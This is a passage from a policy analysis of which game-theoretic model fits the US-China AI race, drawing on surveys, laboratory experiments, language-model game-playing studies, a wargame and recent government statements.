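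Perhaps the most basic objection is that no leader can put a number on extinction or on life under a foreign superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that their numbers serve only to rank the outcomes, and act65 says much the same. A ranking is enough to distinguish a stag hunt from a prisoner's dilemma. But the confidence threshold depends on how much better or worse each outcome is than the others, so a leader who can only rank them may be able to identify the game without knowing what to do.

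## Surveys of what each side wants and thinks the other wants

Researchers can also try to identify the game by surveying officials in each country. The officials could rate the four outcomes for their own side, then rate them as they think the rival's leaders would. Their own ratings would give the payoffs, and comparing their guesses with the rival's ratings would show how well the two sides understand each other.

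### Plous and the nuclear arms race

The usual model of the nuclear arms race was a prisoner's dilemma. The psychologist Plous tested this model in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (1985) by surveying the US Senate and a group of stand-ins for the Soviet political elite, and by reviewing public statements by American and Soviet politicians. Players in a prisoner's dilemma see the same payoff table, but Plous concluded that the superpowers saw different ones and that neither was correct.

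Plous (1993), in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, gave an exact definition of this "perceptual dilemma". Both sides:

- prefer mutual arms reductions to every other outcome
- want above all to avoid disarming while the other side arms
- believe that the other side would most like to arm alone

For the later article, Plous asked members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset to estimate what Soviet and American leaders wanted, and counted their answers as further evidence for a perceptual dilemma.

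A country that puts mutual reductions first and disarming alone last has the preferences of a stag hunt. Suppose that the United States and China both have such preferences about AI, with T, R, P and S at 3, 4, 2 and 0, but each thinks the other has the prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0. As before, the American payoff comes first in each cell. Washington sees this game:

| As Washington sees it | China holds back | China races |
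|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 4, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Beijing sees this one:

| As Beijing sees it | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

In Washington's table, China does better by racing whatever the United States does. Washington therefore expects China to race, and races too, because 2 is better than 0. Beijing reasons the same way about the United States. Both governments reason correctly, but each is wrong about the other's payoffs, so each gets 2 instead of the 4 it would have got from the outcome they both like best.

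Correcting the tables would help but might not be enough. Let b be the probability Washington assigns to China having stag hunt preferences, and h the probability that a China with those preferences would hold back. A China with prisoner's dilemma preferences never holds back, so the overall chance of Chinese restraint is b × h. With these payoffs, Washington holds back only if that chance is at least two thirds. If b is 50 percent, Washington races however large h is. If b is 80 percent, h has to be at least 83 percent. Even if Washington is certain that China has stag hunt preferences, h has to be at least 67 percent, as in an ordinary stag hunt.

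One reason h might be low even if China prefers mutual restraint is that Beijing may misjudge Washington, and Washington may know it. *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War* (O'Neill 1990) describes a model of this kind for nuclear weapons. Each superpower knows that nuclear superiority has no military use, and knows that its adversary understands this too. But it isn't sure the adversary knows that it understands this, so both keep building. A survey that covered only what each side wants and what it thinks the other wants would miss this problem.

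Plous thought that a clear, time-limited series of disarmament initiatives could solve a perceptual dilemma, and had tested a related strategy in an experiment reported in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (1987). The time limit caps what a country loses if its rival doesn't respond. It also reduces what a hostile country would lose by imitating the initiative, which is the difficulty with Kydd's theory of costly signals when the prize is large.

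### Whether to believe the answers

The Soviet half of the 1985 evidence is weak. People standing in for Soviet leaders can report only what they think those leaders wanted. Public declarations add little, because a government that hopes to arm alone also has reason to say it wants peace. Senators had reasons to sound peaceful too, and any who did not answer the questionnaire may have cared less about disarmament than those who did.

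A more serious problem is that dishonest answers could make a prisoner's dilemma look like a perceptual dilemma. Suppose both superpowers preferred to arm alone, judged each other correctly, and lied about their own preferences. Both would then say that they wanted mutual reductions and that the other side wanted an advantage, which is exactly what Plous would expect them to say in a perceptual dilemma.

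The Australian and Israeli legislators' views are useful because the legislators had less reason to flatter either superpower, though they were also further from the decisions. Outsiders also disagreed about which game the superpowers were in. In Australia, federal parliamentarians, business people, soldiers and peace groups more often described a prisoner's dilemma than a perceptual dilemma.

Plous accepts that Soviet and American preferences resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War, and argues only that the perceptual dilemma had become the better model. The same two rivals, with the same kind of weapon, may therefore have played different games at different times. The nuclear surveys don't show which game Washington and Beijing are playing over AI, but the same method could be used to find out.

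### What Americans say about slowing down

Most polls on AI simply ask the American public about restraint, often without mentioning another country. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a September survey of 2,140 adults, 64 percent said that AI was developing too quickly in the United States, and 8 percent said too slowly. Those who said too quickly included 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. A year earlier, Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* found that 67 percent of 1,509 adults favoured a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations are in place, while 16 percent opposed it.

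These answers are weak evidence about which game applies, because each respondent has to guess what China would do. A respondent who assumes China would pause too is comparing R with P, while one who assumes China would carry on is comparing S with P. Both could tell the pollster they favour a pause, but only the second would be willing to hold back alone.

Support for a halt also depends on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June. Given a choice between no regulation and a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, 63 percent chose the ban and 17 percent chose no regulation. But when the alternative was mandatory safety standards, support for the ban fell to 21 percent. Many voters who seem to want a halt would apparently accept safety standards instead, which a country can adopt while continuing to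 race.

Other polls do mention China, usually as a reason not to slow down:

- In a Fox News poll of registered voters, 8 in 10 preferred a careful approach to AI, and 2 in 10 preferred to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China, as Balara (2025) reports in *Voters say go slow on AI development*.
- The polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters in April 2026 to choose between stricter rules and keeping the lead. A majority wanted stricter rules even if the lead might pass to China, writes Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*.
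- In a September 2026 Politico poll, 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind, according to Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*.

The Fox question is the least informative of these, since a voter can want careful development and also expect to stay ahead. The other two come close to comparing S with P. A voter who would slow down even if China pulled ahead ranks S above P, as in chicken or harmony. If the Change Research majority meant what it said about the race as a whole, the usual argument, that the United States must race because China will, would not reflect what most voters want.

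That reading is probably too literal. "Stricter rules" might mean a delay of a few weeks, and the lead would only "potentially" pass to China. Voters also care about the lead. In March 2025 Change Research found that majorities favored keeping America's lead and slowing China's AI development. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that Americans care strongly about keeping an edge over China. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports lower numbers. In its June survey of 3,488 adults, 43 percent thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, 34 percent somewhat important, and 22 percent not too important or not important at all.

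Wanting to lead makes T more attractive, but it doesn't show that T is higher than R. To show that, a pollster would have to ask what the United States should do if China had definitely stopped, and none of these polls did. Gallup found majority support for multilateral cooperation in developing AI, but countries can cooperate on development without slowing down. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 55 percent supported international coordination and 26 percent opposed it, but the proposal was to coordinate standards with allies.

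| What the question asks | What Americans answered | Payoffs compared |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI moving too fast, or should it pause? (no rival mentioned) | 64% say too fast (AP-NORC); 67% favour a pause (Verasight) | depends on what the respondent assumes about China |
| Should the US accept limits even if China may get ahead? | a majority say yes (Swartz); split (Goddard) | S with P |
| How important is it that the US leads? | 43% say extremely or very important (Pew Research Center) | none directly, though it bears on T and S |
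| Should the US stop if China has verifiably stopped? | not asked in these polls | T with R |

Support for restraint in general is large, and support for restraint at the risk of falling behind is smaller but still substantial. These polls don't measure support for restraint that depends on what China does, although that support matters most for telling a stag hunt from a prisoner's dilemma.

Voters also don't choose their government's strategy. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he thinks China would gain an advantage, although 54 percent of Republicans polled think AI is moving too fast. In the same poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said so about competing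 with China. The administration's priorities seem to be nearly the reverse. Roussel and colleagues accept that public concern doesn't necessarily change policy.

### What Chinese respondents say, and what each side expects

There is much less evidence from China. Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI* describes a 2024 survey of students at elite universities. About 80 percent expected AI to do society more good than harm, but only about 26 percent thought it would develop safely regardless of how much China and the United States cooperated.

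A student who thinks that safety depends on cooperation probably ranks mutual cooperation (R) above mutual defection (P), which rules out only deadlock. This view also counts against the idea that educated Chinese people see American talk of shared danger as just a trick. But the students are stand-ins for China's leaders, much as Plous's respondents were for the Soviet leadership, and some of the students were probably thinking of ordinary accidents rather than loss of control.

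*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) comes closest to a survey of both sides. It surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, about six military uses of AI, but did not cover racing or restraint. People who saw greater risks in AI tended to be more supportive of military AI, which surprised the researchers. In most of the formal models, a greater fear of catastrophe makes a country more willing to hold back. The survey suggests that this may not hold for the public, perhaps because people who think AI is powerful enough to be dangerous also want their own army to have it. The correlation doesn't show why, and respondents may have been thinking of risks that had little to do with losing control of superintelligence.

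There is even less evidence about what each side thinks the other wants. When Pew asked Americans which country was ahead in AI, 36 percent said China, 12 percent said the United States, 18 percent said the two were about equal, and 33 percent weren't sure. Most measures put American models several months ahead. The mistake matters because someone who believes China is winning may think the United States has no lead it could give up to be more careful. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* warned years ago that exaggerating China's AI capability could worsen tensions between them.

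The evidence on what each side believes about the other's intentions, rather than its capabilities, is mostly remarks by people arguing for a position. NIPP expects Beijing to cheat on an AI agreement, and the Chinese experts quoted in Global Times suspect even Americans who call for a slowdown. As in a perceptual dilemma, each attributes to the other country something like a preference for racing while its rival holds back, though each could be right, as could the Cold War superpowers.

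American opinion gives Beijing some grounds for suspicion. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 72 percent of Republicans and 61 percent of Democrats supported export controls to keep AI technology from adversaries. These voters may see the controls as a precaution that fits well with safety rules at home, but a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Americans want to slow China and keep their own lead.

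Forecasts of what the rival will do don't show what it wants either. Amodei calls the chance of China joining a pause "very low", but China might refuse because it would rather race while the United States pauses, because it fears the United States would cheat, or because its leaders don't think superintelligence is close. Only the first reason points to a prisoner's dilemma.

### A survey that would identify the game

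No published survey appears to have asked people in both countries to rate all four outcomes for themselves and for the rival. Such a survey would need a specific definition of holding back, such as a six-month pause or a permanent ban.

For a given proposal, two questions would do much of the work:

1. If inspectors had confirmed that the other country had stopped, should yours stop too?
2. If the other country were certain to continue, should yours stop anyway?

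Someone who wants their country to show restraint only if the other does has stag hunt preferences. Wanting restraint only if the other country races means chicken, and wanting it in both cases means harmony. Someone who wants to race in both cases has either prisoner's dilemma or deadlock preferences, and asking whether mutual restraint is better than mutual racing would show which. Pollsters could add these questions to an ordinary public survey.

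Ratings would give more detail, because researchers could also use them to calculate the confidence threshold. The next table uses invented ratings from 0 to 100 to show what a perceptual dilemma over AI would look like.

| Who answers, and about whom | T | R | P | S | Implied game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American officials about the US | 60 | 80 | 30 | 5 | stag hunt, threshold 56% |
| Chinese officials about the US | 85 | 50 | 40 | 0 | prisoner's dilemma |
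| Chinese officials about China | 55 | 75 | 40 | 5 | stag hunt, threshold 64% |
| American officials about China | 90 | 60 | 40 | 0 | prisoner's dilemma |

Average ratings can mislead. Suppose 60 percent of a country's officials rate mutual restraint (R) at 60 and racing alone (T) at 50, while the other 40 percent rate R at 50 and T at 100. The averages are 56 for R and 70 for T, which looks like a prisoner's dilemma even though most of the officials prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. A survey should therefore report how many officials hold each ranking, and preferably how much influence they have. It should also ask what officials think the rival believes about their own country, and how likely they think the rival is to hold back.

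Officials could still lie about themselves. Researchers could reduce the problem by promising anonymity and by asking officials to predict their colleagues' answers, since people may be franker about others. They could also question well-informed people in other countries, as Plous did. These methods would not work equally well on both sides. American legislators and former officials talk to pollsters fairly freely, but Chinese officials would probably need permission to take part, and those who had it might repeat their government's position.

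## Experiments and simulations with people and AI models

In an experiment, a researcher sets the payoffs and records what people do, rather than asking them what they want as a survey does. Experiments can show how closely people follow game theory in a given game, and whether a remedy that works in one game also works in another. They cannot show whether the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or chicken, because the researcher chooses the game.

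### Holding back first

In an experiment published in 1987, Plous tried the same remedy in two games, a prisoner's dilemma and a perceptual dilemma. Each subject played one of the games against an opponent that followed one of two strategies. Under "Status Quo", the opponent matched what the subject did. Under "Disarmament Initiatives", it began with a run of cooperative moves, whatever the subject did, and then started matching.

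Matching alone kept subjects' choices, attitudes and emotions competitive in both games. The run of cooperative moves produced significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma.

The payoffs may explain this. In a perceptual dilemma, a subject arms only because they expect the other side to arm. If the other side disarms several times in a row, the subject has reason to doubt that expectation and does best by disarming too. Matching the subject's moves can't correct the mistaken belief, because a subject who starts by arming sees the other side arm in return, as they expected. In a prisoner's dilemma, repeated disarming by the other side gives the subject several chances to get the highest payoff by arming.

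With the stag hunt payoffs used earlier (T = 3, R = 4, P = 2, S = 0), a government that holds back alone for three rounds while its rival races gets 0 instead of 2 each round, losing 6 in total. If the rival then holds back too, the government gets 4 instead of 2 in each later round and recovers its loss in three rounds, but it never recovers the loss if the rival keeps racing. The government must also be able to survive the rounds in which it holds back alone, which would be hard if the rival could reach superintelligence during them.

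In Yoder and Haynes's laboratory experiment, costly signals reduced competition under the security dilemma but did not end it. This result is less encouraging, but it doesn't contradict Plous. In a perceptual dilemma both sides are wrong to be suspicious, whereas in the model Yoder and Haynes tested the other side may really be hostile, so some caution makes sense even after a friendly first move.

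### A race between two companies

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han designed an experiment about AI development itself. They recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in research, and told each pair of participants that they represented rival companies in a technological race.

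In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an average of nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Choosing Unsafe also earned more points immediately. A player got 2.4 points for choosing Unsafe alone (T), 2 if both chose Unsafe (P), 1 if both chose Safe (R) and 0.6 for choosing Safe alone (S). A single round was therefore a deadlock, with nothing to gain from both choosing Safe.

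At the end of the race, the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 percent risk.

This risk can make the race as a whole a different game from its single rounds. If each player had to pick one option and keep to it, two Safe players would each expect 59 points, from half the prize and nine rounds at 1 point. Two Unsafe players would each expect 68 points with no risk of setbacks, but only 27 if the maximum risk was 60 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that two Safe players do better than two Unsafe ones once the maximum risk is above about 13 percent.

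The table gives the payoffs for the whole race, calculated from their formulas, and the share of Unsafe choices that participants made after the first round.

| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game, if players keep to one option | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109 | 59 | 61 | 5 | deadlock | 64% |
| 60% | 49 | 59 | 27 | 5 | stag hunt, threshold 68% | 56% |
| 90% | 12 | 59 | 7 | 5 | stag hunt, threshold 3% | 56% |

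At 10 percent, the whole race is still a deadlock, so the Unsafe choices in that group were not a failure to cooperate. At 60 percent, a player limited to one option would need to be 68 percent sure that the other player would choose Safe before doing the same. At 90 percent, almost any trust would be enough. Yet participants in the 60 and 90 percent groups chose Unsafe equally often.

Before collecting any data, the researchers had registered a prediction that people would choose Safe more often at 90 percent than at 60. They had also predicted that people's attitudes to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would be related to how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10 percent group later, and its members chose Unsafe significantly more often than the others. People seem to have been more cautious when the danger was large than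 when it was small, but no more cautious when it was very large. If governments behave similarly, a growing fear of catastrophe might encourage less restraint than the falling thresholds in the formal models imply.

The participants also had more options than the table shows, and some of these made always choosing Safe a poor strategy. Against an opponent who always chose Safe, one Unsafe choice in nine rounds would win the whole prize. With a maximum risk of 60 percent, the chance of a setback would be only about 7 percent, and the player could expect 103 points instead of 59. An opponent who copied the Unsafe choice in the next round would draw level, so players needed to be ready to retaliate.

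Against an opponent who always chose Unsafe, the best plan at 90 percent was to choose Safe once and Unsafe from then on. The player would collect about 17 points, compared with 7 for choosing Unsafe from the start. The plan carried no risk because the player would finish half a step behind, and only winners could suffer a setback.

### Imitation and falling behind

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Such exploratory analysis is more likely to find coincidental patterns than a test planned in advance.

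The strongest pattern was that people tended to match their opponent's last choice. Among players who had just chosen Safe and were about level in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. But two people who were both reckless throughout would produce much the same pattern without reacting to each other. The analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which allows for lasting differences between pairs, puts the figure at about 1.3, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

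The evidence on falling behind, the subject of the paper's title, is weaker. In the most detailed analysis, each additional step a player was ahead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but only when both players had just chosen Safe. The effect was barely significant (p = 0.048) and was no longer significant when the researchers left out each player's first choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again. The result fits the frustrated laggard in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model but does not strongly support the model.

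Copying the opponent doesn't show which game is being played either, because it is the best reply in a stag hunt and also a common way to enforce cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

The experiment differs from the AI race in who a disaster harms. In the experiment, a setback harmed only the winner, who lost everything, so staying slightly behind a reckless opponent was a very good plan. If the rival's AI could escape control and harm everyone, finishing second would offer no such protection. The case for treating AI as a stag hunt depends on the fear of a shared catastrophe, which these participants never faced.

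### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same race against copies of themselves. Fernández Domingos and Han are among the co-authors. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The seven models in the main comparison ranged from 17 to 83 percent:

- GPT-5-nano: 17 percent
- Claude Sonnet 5: 22 percent
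- Claude Opus 5: 33 percent
- GPT-5.4-nano: 54 percent
- three Gemini Flash models: between 73 and 83 percent

The models played very differently from one another, which these averages don't show. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe between 12 and 15 percent of the time at every level of risk. People varied much more than any single model. When the researchers sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play, people's races fell into all eleven, while nearly all the races by the two Claude models fell into two.

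In one respect, Claude Opus 5 was closer to theory than the human players were. Fernández Domingos and Han had simulated a population in which successful strategies spread by imitation. When imitation was strong, about 99 percent of choices were Unsafe at a maximum risk of 10 percent, 98 percent at a risk of 60 percent and 2 percent at a risk of 90 percent. To get close to what people did, they had to weaken the imitation and add a lot of random change.

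A model's choices also depended heavily on its instructions. In a separate test, the researchers told models how willing to take risks the executive they were playing was. Changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured attitudes to risk had almost no relation to their Unsafe choices. Changing one sentence in the prompt could therefore greatly alter the result of an AI race simulated with language models.

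It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent. Larger models may do much better, but a model can make a sensible-looking choice without having followed the game.

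The researchers also ran small trials with three, four and five companies, using the two smallest OpenAI models. If Oye is right that cooperation gets harder as the number of players grows, companies in larger groups should choose Unsafe more often. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three companies, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it between 84 and 87 percent of the time at every group size. The payoffs changed along with the number of players, so these trials are a poor test of Oye's argument.

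### Fifteen models and several games

The race experiment used one set of rules, while *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models' behaviour across six games, including the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the stag hunt. It used 1,535 short scenarios about risks from AI, which another model, GPT-5.1, wrote to fit the games' payoffs. In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister has to decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same choice. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended accelerating, and Claude Opus 4.5 recommended accepting the limits.

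Each model advised both sides separately. The table shows how often its two answers led to the outcome with the highest total payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, that outcome was mutual cooperation. In some of the chicken scenarios, the total was at least as high when only one side gave way as when both cooperated.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
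| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 92% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 90% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 87% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 91% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 91% | 85% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | 79% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 87% | 26% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 54% | 20% |
| Average of all 15 models | 47% | 77% | 57% |

The other seven were GPT-5.1, GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5 Nano, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 3B and two sizes of Qwen3. Pham and colleagues tried some newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and, in a wider trial, GPT-5.6, but only in the race game. Neither study includes the strongest models of late 2026.

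In theory, cooperation should be much easier in a stag hunt than in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, but the models' average was only 10 points higher in the stag hunt, and five of the fifteen models did worse there. Defecting in a stag hunt makes sense only if a player doubts that its partner will cooperate, yet models defected even though their partners were copies of themselves. The models did best in chicken, perhaps because the scenarios made the result of mutual defection sound so terrible.

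The models' choices also depended on how the researchers presented the game. When the researchers removed the story from the prisoner's dilemmas and showed only the payoffs, the models chose the equilibrium, in which both sides defect, about 91 percent of the time. Adding numbers to the stories in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken reduced the share of best joint outcomes by about 11 percentage points. A government that asked a model for advice might therefore get a different answer if it sent a payoff table instead of a description of the problem.

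Cobben and colleagues then tried five remedies on six of the models by adding text to the scenarios. The most effective was a trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side. This raised the share of best joint outcomes across all the games by 31 percentage points, compared with 3 for binding contracts.

In chicken, two of the remedies made crashes more common, raising them from 6 percent of cases to 38 percent with contracts and 26 percent with messages. In these scenarios, a model learned that the other side would swerve, and it often drove straight on. The theory predicts this danger, and the results show how much harm a government could do by offering reassurance after mistaking chicken for a stag hunt.

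### Experts in the role of governments

People who play a government in a simulation can do much more than choose between two options. *Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game about the race to "radically transformative AI", which is roughly AGI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened in 43 sessions between September 2020 and July 2024.

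Four teams usually play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, one from each country. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policies and divides its research effort among projects, without knowing what the others are doing. Teams can keep their actions secret. When a team deploys the most advanced AI, a dice roll helps determine whether the system is safe.

Most sessions had 8 to 12 players, who came from AI companies, insurance companies, think tanks, universities and training courses. Five sessions took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, many of whose members worry about AI. In at least 10 sessions, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance. At least 39 of the 43 sessions included some players with expert knowledge.

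Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. The facilitator then asked each team in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a strong research programme cheated. Cheating was harder if the teams had put more effort into verification.

No team delayed deploying its most advanced system because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Teams playing companies often told governments how important safety was and then neglected it themselves.

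In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of such attacks to discourage a race, but in these games the teams raced anyway. MAIM's supporters recommend making threats clear in advance, which the players may not have done, so the games raise doubts about MAIM but don't fully test it.

The rules probably encouraged some of this behaviour. Teams could win by building up military, cyber or diplomatic power, which makes racing alone more attractive. Players could also see the last round coming, which weakens cooperation, and many of the broken agreements were hasty deals made near the end. Real governments are much less certain to see a last round coming.

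The account also relies heavily on the judgment of three people, who designed the game, ran the sessions, decided how the players' actions turned out and wrote the paper with a fourth author. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. Their account is better evidence of how an agreement could fail than of how often that would happen.

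### What the players can tell us about heads of state

The volunteers in the race experiment had two minutes for each decision and played for a £2 prize, while a president has months, a staff and much more to lose. Higher stakes might make a leader more careful than the volunteers, or more afraid of losing, so the volunteers' 56 percent rate of Unsafe choices can't predict what a government would do.

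Comparisons between two versions of an experiment are more useful, because many of the differences between volunteers and leaders affect both versions. Plous's result depends only on a player noticing that a rival keeps holding back and wanting to do the same. A leader could do that if the rival's restraint were visible. Subjects usually see exactly what the other player did, but a government may not know whether its rival has secretly resumed training a model. Leaders also have to persuade their own cabinets, armies and voters, and a friendly gesture may convince only some of them.

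None of the role-players delayed deployment, which is striking because they probably understood AI better than most heads of state do, and many were already worried about it. But a disaster in a game hurts nobody, and players who have spent hours working towards an advanced AI may want to see what happens when they switch it on.

Players can also know the subject without knowing how the leader they play would act. The facilitators noticed that even American players found it hard to switch quickly from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. Of the 35 sessions held in person, 21 were in Britain and none was in China, so most of the people playing the Chinese government were presumably outsiders. The facilitators report that the team playing China was usually more consistent and responsible than the team playing the United States. This suggests what informed Westerners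 think of the Chinese government, and a perceptual dilemma depends on such beliefs, but it is weak evidence of how that government would behave.

AI models are weak stand-ins for leaders, since one sentence of instructions can change their choices. They matter more as possible advisers. If Washington and Beijing consulted different models, one might recommend restraint while the other recommended racing. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models with each other, the share of best joint outcomes fell by 6 percentage points on average, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models.

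## What the two governments' conduct can and cannot show

Washington and Beijing are both racing, but they would do that in a prisoner's dilemma, a deadlock or a stag hunt without trust.

Seeing a government race reveals little about whether it has prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt preferences. As a rough illustration, suppose an observer thinks the two are equally likely. A government with prisoner's dilemma preferences would certainly race, and one with stag hunt preferences is distrustful enough to race 90 percent of the time. After seeing the government race, the observer should lower the chance of stag hunt preferences only from 50 to 47 percent. Ten more years of racing would add little, because the same distrust could explain those years too.

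Now suppose the rival stops, inspectors confirm it, and the government continues anyway. If 95 percent of governments with prisoner's dilemma preferences would do that, and 10 percent of those with stag hunt preferences, the chance that this government has stag hunt preferences falls to about 10 percent.

### Observations that would tell the games apart

| Situation | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
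|---|---|---|---|
| The rival has verifiably stopped | races on and exploits the pause | stops too | races on and exploits the pause |
| The rival is certain to race | races | races | holds back |
| The government could prove its own restraint, at a cost | pays only as part of an enforceable deal | pays, because a reassured rival will hold back too | avoids it, because a reassured rival will race |
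| The government could offer to stop if the rival does | may offer, but cheats if it can | offers, and keeps its word if it trusts the rival | would rather announce that it will never stop |

The first two rows are the most informative and correspond to the two survey questions proposed earlier. If the contest is a game of chicken, we should also see public, hard-to-reverse commitments to racing.

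A government's interest in verification is weak evidence of which game it is playing, because a government in any of the three would accept a joint pause that inspectors could enforce. Volunteering to be inspected first is better evidence of stag hunt preferences, but refusing proves little, because inspections can expose military secrets.

Neither country has verifiably stopped, so neither has faced the first test. The public record consists of statements, plans, trade rules and summit agreements, most of which are only indirect evidence about the other rows.

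### What Washington has said and done

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. The plan describes a race for global dominance in AI and recommends lighter regulation, faster data centre construction and tighter enforcement of chip export controls. It also recommends government testing of frontier models for national security risks, and research on understanding and controlling AI systems.

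On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, Trump was asked directly about doing so. He said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he accepted a need for some regulation but gave no details. He blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who were raising "things that won't happen".

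Taken at face value, these remarks describe a large prize and little expected harm from catastrophe, which points to a prisoner's dilemma. They fit deadlock about as well, because a leader who thinks the danger is imaginary and expects to win has little to gain from a mutual pause, even a perfectly verified one. But Trump wasn't asked what he would do if China had already stopped.

The remarks might also be posturing. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes a president who sees AI leadership as central to the contest with China, and allies who dismiss the companies' fears as overblown or self-serving. A president with stag hunt preferences who expected China to race would have reason to say the same things in public, particularly before an election and a summit.

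Reports of Trump's speech to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November differ on a word that affects what he was opposing. According to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on White House pool reports, he called AI "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements", and opposed "any form of robust regulation" that would stifle it. According to the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), he opposed "globalist" regulation. Opposing robust regulation would rule out strict American rules, whereas opposing globalist regulation would come closer to ruling out a joint limit with China. He was not responding to a Chinese offer in either version.

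The administration has asked for some precautions at home. On 29 September, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. A company can do both without slowing its development of models, so the accord is little evidence of whether Washington would accept a slowdown. However, auditors could be useful if an agreement required checks on American laboratories.

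Decisions about chip exports are a better guide than speeches, because restricting exports costs money. The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it blocked even the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules, then reversed that decision in the summer. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue.

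Policy then moved the other way when the Commerce Department announced further restrictions three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The restrictions extend to chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) says this part limits several countries' ability to give Chinese companies remote access.

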